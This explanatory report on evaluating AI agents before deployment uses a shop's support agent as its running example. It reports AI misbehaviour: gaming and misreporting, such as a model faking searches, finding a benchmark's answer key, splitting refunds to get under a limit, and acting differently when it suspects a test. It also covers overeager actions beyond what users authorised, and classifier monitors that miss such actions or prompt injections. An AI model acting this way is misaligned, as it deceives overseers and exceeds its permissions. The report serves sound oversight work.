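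A failure that occurs because the model thinks it is in a simulation is harder to dismiss, because the model could also mistake a real case for a simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers, reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations when asked which they were. Many of these came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. A model might make the same mistake when a customer writes "just testing, can you refund order 123?"

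### Failures that nobody imagined

People who write test cases can include only the mistakes they think of. OpenAI encountered a new mistake with GPT-5.1 that its researchers call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A test that checks whether the model searches when it should might well have counted this as a success.

The shop's agent could surprise its developer in a similar way. Suppose it is allowed to pay refunds of up to $50, and a customer is owed $80. The agent makes two payments of $40. If the test cases check each payment against the limit, both pass, and the developer won't discover the split refund until he thinks to add up the payments for each order.

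Tests built around known failures may also be poor at predicting how common those failures will be. OpenAI keeps sets of "challenging prompts", real prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether these prompts could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. Among 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7, about what chance would give. A method that replayed ordinary conversations was right in 12. The researchers were assessing their own method, and 13 cases are few, but real users had written the challenging prompts, which is an advantage over most prepared test cases.

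### Tuning to the tests

The developer probably reached 200 out of 200 by fixing the agent after each failure, and he may also have corrected a fixture or relaxed a scoring rule. The perfect score therefore partly measures how well the agent, the fixtures and the scoring fit one another.

In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, a later set of rules agreed with the expected answers in all 240 results, from five versions of the system on the same 48 cases. The paper describes this as support for the rules being compatible with those fixtures, but not for their covering new cases. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark on catching agent failures, acknowledges that it was developed adaptively on the same data throughout, so a pass on new material would count only if one of its main components were frozen beforehand.

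Testing the final version on fresh cases solves much of the problem. NAAIMES also advises evaluators who revise their procedure to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If the shop's developer did this, the manager could see that the agent had reached 200 on the ninth attempt.

The company that built the model may also have tuned it to the tests, deliberately or not, if public test questions ended up in its training data. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The model must also be unable to find the answers during the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, during a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, recognised the style of the questions, worked out which benchmark they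 came from, found the answer key and used it. The shop should at least keep its fixtures out of any folder the agent can search.

### Simulated tools and short histories

A simulated payment tool usually responds immediately and without errors. The real one may time out after the money has left the account. An agent that sensibly tries again will then pay the customer twice, which can't happen in a simulation without timeouts. Most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with deliberately introduced tool failures, but some did noticeably worse when requests were reworded as a real customer might phrase them.

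Simulations can also make an agent look better behaved than it is. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports four ways in which a simulated business system silently returned wrong results. When an agent used a form of query the system didn't recognise, it received an empty list instead of an error message. When it misspelled the name of a field, it received the whole database, with no sign that its filter had failed. Every request about a portfolio returned the same plausible figures. Finally, a broader search always returned the same 50 records, which never included the ones the agent was supposed to leave alone, so it could not overstep its task whatever it tried. No failing test revealed this last problem, and the researchers found it only by looking for ways the simulation might be protecting the agent.

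Small differences between simulation and reality can make a predicted rate far too low. Williams and colleagues predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the underestimate to differences between their simulated environment and the real one, even though they had started from real conversations.

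A different problem emerged in 2026, when several laboratories discovered that test environments they had thought were isolated could reach real systems, and that agents in them could affect outside organisations. The shop's developer should therefore give the agent a test login that cannot move money or delete anything, so that it does no damage if the simulation turns out to be connected to real systems.

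Prepared test cases also tend to begin with a fresh ticket. A real ticket may have 14 messages over three weeks, including one in which an employee promises a refund and another in which a colleague withdraws it. An agent never tested on such a history may mistake the withdrawn promise for an approval. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Williams and colleagues kept the earlier part of each real conversation and regenerated only the next response. They note that this can miss the way users and models adapt to each other, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is weak evidence that simulating more turns after a real history adds little, but it doesn't show that tests can leave out the history itself.

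### Wrong answer keys and broken scoring

Even well-known benchmarks contain many errors. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because they were faulty. On the remaining tasks, the agents were significantly more accurate. They also looked less overconfident, because the faulty answer keys had counted confident, correct answers as wrong.

Some errors favour the agent instead. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes a τ-bench task in which a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The benchmark also marks an agent that does nothing as correct, and such an agent outscored one of OpenAI's models on it. The developer's 100 look-alike fixtures would have the same weakness without the other 100.

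Wrong answer keys also make a perfect score weaker evidence of accuracy. An agent that is always right will fail any test case whose key is wrong. If an agent passes all 200 cases and some of the keys turn out to be wrong, it either made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the keys or learned the wrong answers through tuning.

The code that adds up the results can be faulty too. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, a summary table left out one of the rules, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as zeros. In *CatchBench*, a bug gave every method a score of zero, which the researchers noticed because one method scored zero even though it had been given the right answers. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) deliberately inserted seven kinds of defect into the scoring code of a retail and airline benchmark and of a purpose-built test domain. Eight checks together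 detected every kind in all three settings.

The shop's developer can do a simple version in an afternoon by running three scripted agents through his fixtures: one that never closes a ticket, one that always closes the second ticket, and one that follows the answer key. They should score 100, 100 and 200. Any other result means something is wrong with the scoring.

If a language model does the scoring, the evaluator needs to check it again whenever the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that three automatic graders approved failed repairs from stronger coding agents more often than failed repairs from weaker ones on the same tasks, though it does not claim that this is a general law. A grader that was accurate for last year's agent may still be too lenient towards this year's, whose mistakes could be more convincing.

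### Models that recognise a test

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked to. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

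Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. Anthropic has instead looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems in a software benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the training had also made models more aware of their situation. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and fell when they added such reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising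 the tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give its verdict on one leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

Other findings point to a weaker effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed its answers little, if at all. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24%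 of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but the researchers saw no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then decided that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

An agent that confuses two complaints because it misread one will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test. These findings give the shop more reason to worry about behaviour that the agent could hold back while someone is watching, such as getting around an approval step. The developer's 200 fixtures are weak evidence about that kind of behaviour, especially if every customer in them is called Test User, which would make the test easy to recognise.

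### What the developer may claim

The 3% bound is well below the 50% limit for closing tickets, but it comes from fixtures in which half of the tickets were real duplicates. If only 1 in 10 of the tickets the agent considers in real use is a duplicate, and it closes all of those, a 3% false-action rate would make about 21% of its closures wrong. That is still under the 50% limit, which assumes a wrong closure costs $2. If the true cost is $20, the limit falls to 5%, and 21% is well over it.

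A cap on the agent's actions can make up for some of this uncertainty, because it limits the loss even if the prepared test cases are unrepresentative. If the agent may close 20 tickets a day and an employee reads the log every evening, at most 20 closures can go wrong before somebody notices. At an estimated $2 per wrong closure, that would cost $40, or $400 if the manager's estimate is ten times too low.

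A 3% bound would be too high for refunds, where the limit is 2%. Capping refunds at $20 each would raise the limit to 5%, but Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and an error that large would turn 3% into 5.25%. The manager would therefore need evidence from real refunds before letting the agent issue them without approval. For deletions, the bound is so far above the limit that it cannot justify any trial without approval.

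Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend a "restricted claim report", which gives the original claim, the narrower claim that the evidence supports, and the reason for the difference. Here the original claim is that the agent can safely close tickets without approval. The developer could replace it with the statement below, leaving out the second paragraph if he wrote the cases by hand.

> We ran version 12 of the support agent once on each of 200 prepared cases, with simulated tools. It closed the second ticket in all 100 cases where that ticket was a duplicate, and left both tickets open in the 100 cases where they only looked alike. A colleague who had not written the cases checked the answer keys and the record of the agent's actions. We did not use these cases to develop the agent. We drew them at random from a generator, whose rules we attach. For look-alike tickets from that generator,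 the 95% upper bound on the share that this version wrongly closes is 3%. We do not claim that its error rate on our customers' tickets is below 3%. We have not tested whether people can mislead it, and these results do not cover refunds, account deletions or any later version of the agent. We propose that the agent close up to 20 tickets a day without approval for ten working days. It will log every closure, and an employee will read the log each evening. Staff can reopen any ticket, and a reply from the customer will reopen it automatically. After the ten days, the agent will need approval again unless the manager decides otherwise.

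## Why did one safeguard miss 6% of dangerous actions in one test and 81% in another?

In 2026, Anthropic widened an agent's authority much as the support manager is considering. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user before it edited files or ran most commands. In auto mode, a second language model (the classifier) reviews proposed actions in the user's place and allows or blocks each one. Anthropic released this mode as a preview on 24 March with a short announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

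In published tests, this classifier missed between 6% and 81% of dangerous actions. These rates can all be accurate because the testers used different kinds of dangerous action, and a classifier can be much better at spotting some kinds than others.

The March results come from Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent test, AmPermBench. The August results come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A dash marks a rate the test did not measure.

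| Date | What the classifier judged | Sample | Maker of the test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Anthropic | – | 0.4% |
| March | Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Anthropic | 17% | – |
| March | Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Anthropic | 5.7% | – |
| April | AmPermBench, all actions | 253, of which 142 unsafe | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 19.8% |
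| April | AmPermBench, only actions the classifier examined | 160, of which 91 unsafe | Ji and colleagues | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| August | Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | Anthropic, through a research vendor | 11% | – |
| August | Synthetic attacks, before and after improvements | Not given | Apollo Research | 12%, then 7% | – |

### The gap is too large to be chance

Anthropic calls the 52 actions "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate on such actions is roughly 9% to 30%. This range is approximate because Anthropic's published rates don't all correspond to whole numbers of actions. For example, the 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage would be 3.4 of the 52 actions. Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

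For the 1,000 synthetic cases, the range is about 4% to 7% if the cases are independent. For AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues give a range of 73.8% to 87.4%, which allows for one request often leading to several actions. None of the three ranges overlap, so the tests must have measured different things.

The 52 overeager actions may also be easier to spot than most. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are subtler, the classifier misses more than 17% of all overeager actions.

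### Some dangers are easier to see

In the synthetic cases, an agent tries to send confidential data outside the company. The danger is usually clear from the command alone, whatever the user asked for, although Anthropic disguised many of the attempts.

Overeager actions are harder to judge, because whether deleting a file is right depends on what the user requested. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

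AmPermBench focuses on this problem. Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 requests covering four administrative tasks: deleting old branches of a program's code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in precision, in how many items they could cover and in how much was at stake. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel one of his old jobs, but the queue also holds colleagues' jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which items each user had authorised, and a language model applied it to the agent's 253 actions. A person who independently judged 50 of these actions agreed with the model on 44.

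A checker for the shop's agent could show the same pattern. It would probably stop an email that sends the whole customer list to a stranger. It would have more trouble when the agent proposes to delete an account because a customer wrote "please take me off your list", since the right action depends on what she meant. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement that auto mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous.

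The classifier's higher miss rate in AmPermBench than in Anthropic's tests is more likely due to safe and unsafe actions being harder to tell apart than to the classifier being more lenient. A more lenient classifier would have blocked fewer harmless actions, but this one blocked more of them, 19.8% compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic.

In Anthropic's own tests, making the classifier more lenient raised its miss rate. The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and strict, and by itself it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. The second checks the blocked actions more carefully, which cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade because a false block interrupts the agent's work, though the agent usually tries another approach. A shop that cared more about misses could use the first stage alone, but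 about 1 in 12 of its harmless actions would then need a second attempt or an employee's approval.

The mix of tasks affects the miss rate even within AmPermBench. The classifier missed 53.1% of the unsafe job cancellations and 92.9% of the unsafe actions on stored files. The storage task produced 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, and without it the overall miss rate would be about 64%. A miss rate therefore depends on which kinds of dangerous actions occur, though not on how common dangerous actions are overall.

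### What the classifier never examined

To save time, auto mode allows some routine categories of action without running the classifier. In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 actions fell into these categories, and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. Ji and colleagues count all 51 as misses. This is fair from the user's point of view, because an unsafe action does the same damage whether the classifier misjudged it or never checked it.

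The share of dangerous actions that a check stops is the share it examines multiplied by the share of examined actions it blocks. In AmPermBench, the classifier examined 64% of the unsafe actions and blocked about 30% of those, so it stopped 19% overall. If the shop buys a checker that catches 90% of the wrong refunds it examines, but it examines only card refunds and half of the wrong refunds go out as store credit, it will catch 45% of all wrong refunds.

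However, actions the classifier never examined explain only a small part of the gap. Anthropic's 17% is the classifier's own miss rate, so the closest AmPermBench figure is the 70.3% miss rate among actions the classifier examined. Unexamined actions therefore account for about 11 of the 64 points between 17% and 81%. Most of the other 53 points probably come from the harder workload.

Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 38 of the 128 requests with every check switched off and 42 with auto mode. Safe completions rose only for restarting services, from 14 out of 32 to 19. They fell from 7 to 6 for clearing out stored files and did not change for the other two tasks. Each request ran only once in each condition, so a difference of four could easily be luck.

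### Later versions

Ji and colleagues tested the April version of auto mode, with only Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. The drop from 17% in March to 11% in August doesn't show an improvement, because the August commands were clearly dangerous and the March actions were overeager.

Apollo Research's figures compare two versions of the classifier on the same attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

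That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with others that Apollo had kept back. The second group is better evidence, since Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to it. In that group, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12 attacks in 100, the new one would catch 6 of those and miss about 2 others, so it would miss about 8 in total. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind. These results are weaker evidence about ambiguous requests, and the obvious way to test those would be to run AmPermBench on the current version.

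### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode.

The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts are independent, and 4.1% if the ten attempts at each scenario always end the same way.

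Both bounds describe the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic reports that with the safeguards off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, or about 1 in 1,100. The classifier had almost nothing to stop, so the result is very weak evidence of how often it misses an injected action. A reviewer's contribution is easier to measure on a model that is easier to fool. In the same tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time under the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's own coding product, a reduction of about 70%.

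The bounds also apply only to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs tried. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported in August that an attack outside that set had worked in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but three successes are enough to show that attacks outside the set can work.

### How 1,053 people did on the same commands

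A classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands may still be an improvement if people miss more. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were joining a coding study. They worked with an agent in an environment the vendor had prepared, approving or rejecting its requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

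The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the classifier and the testers would have helped very little. The classifier alone missed 116 commands, and the two together missed 110. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have missed about 100. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands. If the manager puts an automatic checker in front of her staff, multiplying the two miss rates would probably underestimate how many commands they miss together.

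The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Outside the study, Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests to act. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, which shows they are willing to disagree, although people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The tester study is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known in each case.

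### Was Anthropic right to change the default?

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". A good argument for this standard is that a default should be better than what it replaces, and most users were not reviewing actions carefully. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that in effect let it run any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals turned off. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none.

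Real developers are probably more careful than the testers in the study, who were working in someone else's project and had no work of their own to lose. That would reduce the classifier's advantage on clearly dangerous commands, but probably not reverse it. Even if developers stopped three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would stop only 41%, compared with the classifier's 89%.

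The study offers much less support for ambiguous requests. A developer usually knows which branches are hers and which are a colleague's. The classifier often lacks this information, because its input includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the results of earlier actions. The testers lacked it too, because someone else had prepared the project. The classifier does badly on such requests in AmPermBench, but no human reviewers took that test, so these results don't show which would do better.

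Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence has the advantage of coming from people's own projects.

But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions in each mode were flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Auto mode looks worse whenever its sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Users also chose their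 mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, and people who follow that advice will have more serious accidents in manual mode because more is at stake there.

Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it sells the product, and it reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also designed or commissioned every test in the table except AmPermBench, which gave by far the worst result. In its favour, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number". It also runs the same risk itself, as its employees said that almost everyone in the company uses auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

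On balance, the evidence supports the new default for routine coding by people who would otherwise approve requests without reading them or turn the requests off. It doesn't support using auto mode in place of someone who reads each request. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling the change "arguably a regression" for users who approve every action carefully.

### A typical reviewer is a low bar

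A check can meet the standard of a typical human reviewer and still let through more harm than anyone should accept. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 refunds the shop's agent proposes are wrong, at $50 each. The table applies different miss rates to those 30. The careful employee's 5% is invented, and the other rates come from the tests above.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | Wrong refunds paid | Loss per 1,000 refunds |
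| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff as inattentive as the testers | 86.4% | 26 | $1,296 |
| Classifier, on obvious errors | 11% | 3 | $165 |
| Classifier, on ambiguous cases | 81% | 24 | $1,215 |
| Careful employee | 5% | 1 or 2 | $75 |

The classifier beats inattentive staff in both of its rows, though only slightly in the second. It loses $90 more than a careful employee on obvious errors and $1,140 more on ambiguous cases, while having the employee review 1,000 refunds costs $1,000. The better choice between the two therefore depends on which kind of error the shop mostly sees.

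The manager can find out by giving her staff and the checker the same refunds from her own tickets, including some ambiguous ones. She could also use the vendor's method and occasionally slip a wrong refund into the approval queue, with payment disabled, to see whether anyone rejects it. If her staff are as inattentive as the testers, she already has little reason under the cost rule to keep paying for their reviews in their present form.

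Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). Under the new default, somebody has to notice that the stakes are high and change the setting before the agent acts. The shop could avoid relying on that by having its software require approval for every account deletion.

Human review will protect those accounts only if reviewers do much better than the testers did. Requiring review only for deletions should help, because staff would see about 5 or 6 requests a day instead of hundreds, and the testers did best when they had seen few requests. But even then, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The shop would probably have to change the task as well, for example by enabling the approve button only after the employee has read the customer's original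 message and confirmed what she asked for.

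## What can supervised and live use add to the tests?

Running the agent on the shop's real tickets can show the manager how often it errs on them, which prepared cases can't. She can start before she gives the agent any new authority, by comparing its proposals with her staff's decisions. Once it acts alone on some cases, she can also see the results of its actions. The table lists five sources of evidence, starting with the least risky.

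| Source | What it measures | What it can't show | Cost to the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay of past tickets | Agreement with what staff did | How customers would respond to the agent's own actions, or whether staff were right | Computing, and time spent on disagreements |
| Shadow mode | The same, on today's tickets | The same | The same, plus a few weeks' wait |
| Approval records | How often staff reject a proposal | Errors that staff miss | $1 per proposal |
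| Staged release | What follows from the agent's own actions | Rare errors, and errors that take months to surface | Losses from wrong actions, up to a cap |
| Random audit | The error rate among actions nobody approved | Errors that the auditor misses | Perhaps $3 per audited action |

### Replaying old tickets

The developer can replay last month's refund requests by giving the agent each ticket as it stood before the employee decided, then comparing the agent's decision with the employee's. At 1,000 requests a day, a month supplies about 30,000 cases, of which about 600 call for restraint. The cases have the same mix as the shop's real requests, and no customer can lose anything in the replay.

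Problems arise when the agent does something the employee didn't. For example, the employee may have paid at once, while the agent would first have asked for a photo of the damage. The developer can count the case as a disagreement or invent a reply, but he can't learn from the log what the customer would have sent.

*The Stochastic Gap* tests how well a log can predict an agent's later performance, using a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million steps. It uses the earliest 80% of purchases to build a simulated agent that takes the step most often taken in the same situation. The agent hands the decision to a person if the situation is rare, involves a lot of money, or has too many likely next steps. The table shows the agent's results on the remaining 20% as it was allowed to handle less predictable situations alone.

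| Decisions handed to a person, per purchase | Predicted accuracy of the agent's own steps | Realised accuracy | Purchases completed "safely" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.02 | 72.1% | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| 2.26 | 67.5% | 63.7% | 49.6% |
| 1.90 | 65.4% | 61.5% | 45.2% |

The accuracy predictions were close but slightly optimistic. In the middle row, they implied an error rate of 32.5%, but the actual rate was 36.3%.

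The drop in the last column isn't in itself evidence that less oversight makes purchasing less safe, because its direction follows from the definitions. A step counts as correct if it matches the next step in the log, and every step handed to a person counts as correct automatically. A purchase is "safe" if all its steps are correct. Handing over fewer decisions can therefore lower the safe share but never raise it, and handing over all of them would make it 100%, however badly people decided. Only the size of the drop is informative, at about 10 points for roughly one fewer human decision per purchase.

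A mismatch with the log may also be harmless. If the agent records an invoice before the delivery and the employee recorded them in the opposite order, the company may lose nothing. But after each mismatch, the test returns the agent to the path the company followed, so an early mistake never affects a later step. The 45.2% could therefore make a real agent look worse or better than it is, and the agent tested was not a language model.

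### When the old decision was wrong

Replay treats the employee's decision as the right answer. If staff wrongly paid 1% of last month's refunds, an agent that copied them perfectly would show no errors, while an agent that got every case right would appear wrong in 1% of them. That may be tolerable for refunds, where the limit is 2%. For deletions, where the limit is 0.005%, the same rate of staff mistakes would make it impossible to tell from replay whether the agent met the limit.

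Sometimes the employee was right for a reason that nobody wrote down. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a pilot in which an agent diagnosed problems in a recommender system, the software that chooses what to show each user, and drafted changes for operators to approve. Some of the operators' decisions depended on an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze that was not in the agent's instructions. In the shop, an employee might refuse a refund because a colleague had mentioned that the customer was under investigation. Replay would correctly count the agent's payment as an error, but improving the agent would not fix it until someone recorded the investigation.

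People may also disagree about the right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the shop's staff differ as much about late returns, the agent's measured error rate will depend partly on whose decisions the developer used.

The usual remedy is to have a senior employee judge the cases where the agent and the first employee disagreed, without knowing which decision was the agent's. She should also judge a random sample of the cases where they agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

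### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent handles today's tickets alongside the staff, who decide and act as usual. Nobody could have tuned it to these tickets, and it has to work with the real order system, including slow responses and missing records. It also faces new problems, such as a courier strike, on the day they start.

Staff should not see the agent's proposals before deciding. An employee who has just read "refund $38" is more likely to refund $38, which makes her decision weaker evidence of whether the agent was right.

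The agent proposes about 883 refunds a day, so it would take a morning to produce the 149 proposals needed to test the refund limit. The manager would do better to collect them over several weeks, since tickets from one morning may involve the same faulty product or the same fraudster. Someone has to judge each of the 149, because agreeing with the employee doesn't prove that a proposal is correct.

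Shadow mode can also show how much work the agent would leave for people, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong.

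But customers still respond to what the employee did, not to what the agent would have done. If the agent would have paid twice after a timeout, the second payment never happens. Finding errors like that requires letting the agent act, first with approval.

### Why a low correction rate is ambiguous

Suppose the shop's existing approval records show that staff reject 0.5% of the refunds the agent proposes. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes widening an agent's authority based partly on its correction rate, but warns that a low rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

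If p is the true share of proposals that are wrong and d is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch, the observed rate of justified rejections is p × d, so p is that rate divided by d.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured how well people catch an agent's mistakes. Participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained a planted error that produced no warning. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants resolved 27.8% of the errors (10 of 36) in the first round and 51.4% (18 of 35) in the second. To resolve an error, they had to notice it, correct it and check the correction, so they probably noticed more errors than they resolved. Anthropic's paid testers, who only had to reject a command, stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

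| Share of errors caught (d) | Where the share comes from | True error rate if staff reject 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 0.5% |
| 51.4% | *Looks Fine to Me*, second round | 1.0% |
| 27.8% | *Looks Fine to Me*, first round | 1.8% |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers | 3.7% |

The same log is thus compatible with an agent well inside the 2% limit and with one at nearly twice that limit.

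The manager can decide whether the present reviews are worth their cost without knowing d. In every row of the table, they catch errors in 0.5% of refunds at $50 each, which saves 25 cents per refund, and they cost $1 per refund. She needs d to decide whether to drop the reviews or improve them. If the true error rate is 0.5%, even a perfect review would cost more than it saved. At 3.7%, a perfect review would save a net 84 cents per refund, but she would miss that saving if she took the low correction rate to mean that the agent is competent.

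Rejections can also overstate errors. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system at the technology company T-Tech, where an agent suggests actions and operators accept or correct them. The paper estimates, from samples of 9,370 rejected suggestions, that 37.2% were acceptable. In those cases, operators had softened the wording, added an optional check, or followed a different but permitted procedure. If the same share of the shop's rejections were of acceptable suggestions, staff would be catching real errors in 0.31% of refunds, and a d of 13.6% would imply a true error rate of 2.3% instead of 3.7%.

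### Planting known errors

The manager can estimate d as Anthropic's vendor did, by planting wrong proposals in the approval queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many her staff reject. Weber and Taneja recommend repeating these seeded checks periodically.

Suppose she plants 100 wrong refunds over a month and staff reject 60. The estimate of d is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%, so the 0.5% rejection rate implies a true error rate of roughly 0.7% to 1.0%. Sampling error in the rejection rate widens this range a little. The reviews cost $100.

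A small number of seeds is much less useful, especially when reviewers are careless. If staff reject 3 of 20 seeds, the estimated rejection rate is 15%, but the interval runs from about 3% to 38%. The agent's true error rate could then be anywhere from 1.3% to nearly 16%.

The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the agent's real ones. Even a careless reviewer would notice a $5,000 refund for a pair of socks, so catching it is weak evidence of careful review. It is better to reuse mistakes the agent has made before, with the names and order numbers changed. Planted errors should also be rare. If one proposal in ten is suddenly wrong, staff will start reading carefully, and the manager will learn only how they perform during a test. She can tell them that some errors will be planted without saying when.

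She has to measure d at the normal workload, and again when the workload changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, and finds that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. A value of d measured while staff handle 20 requests a day may greatly overstate d when they handle 500.

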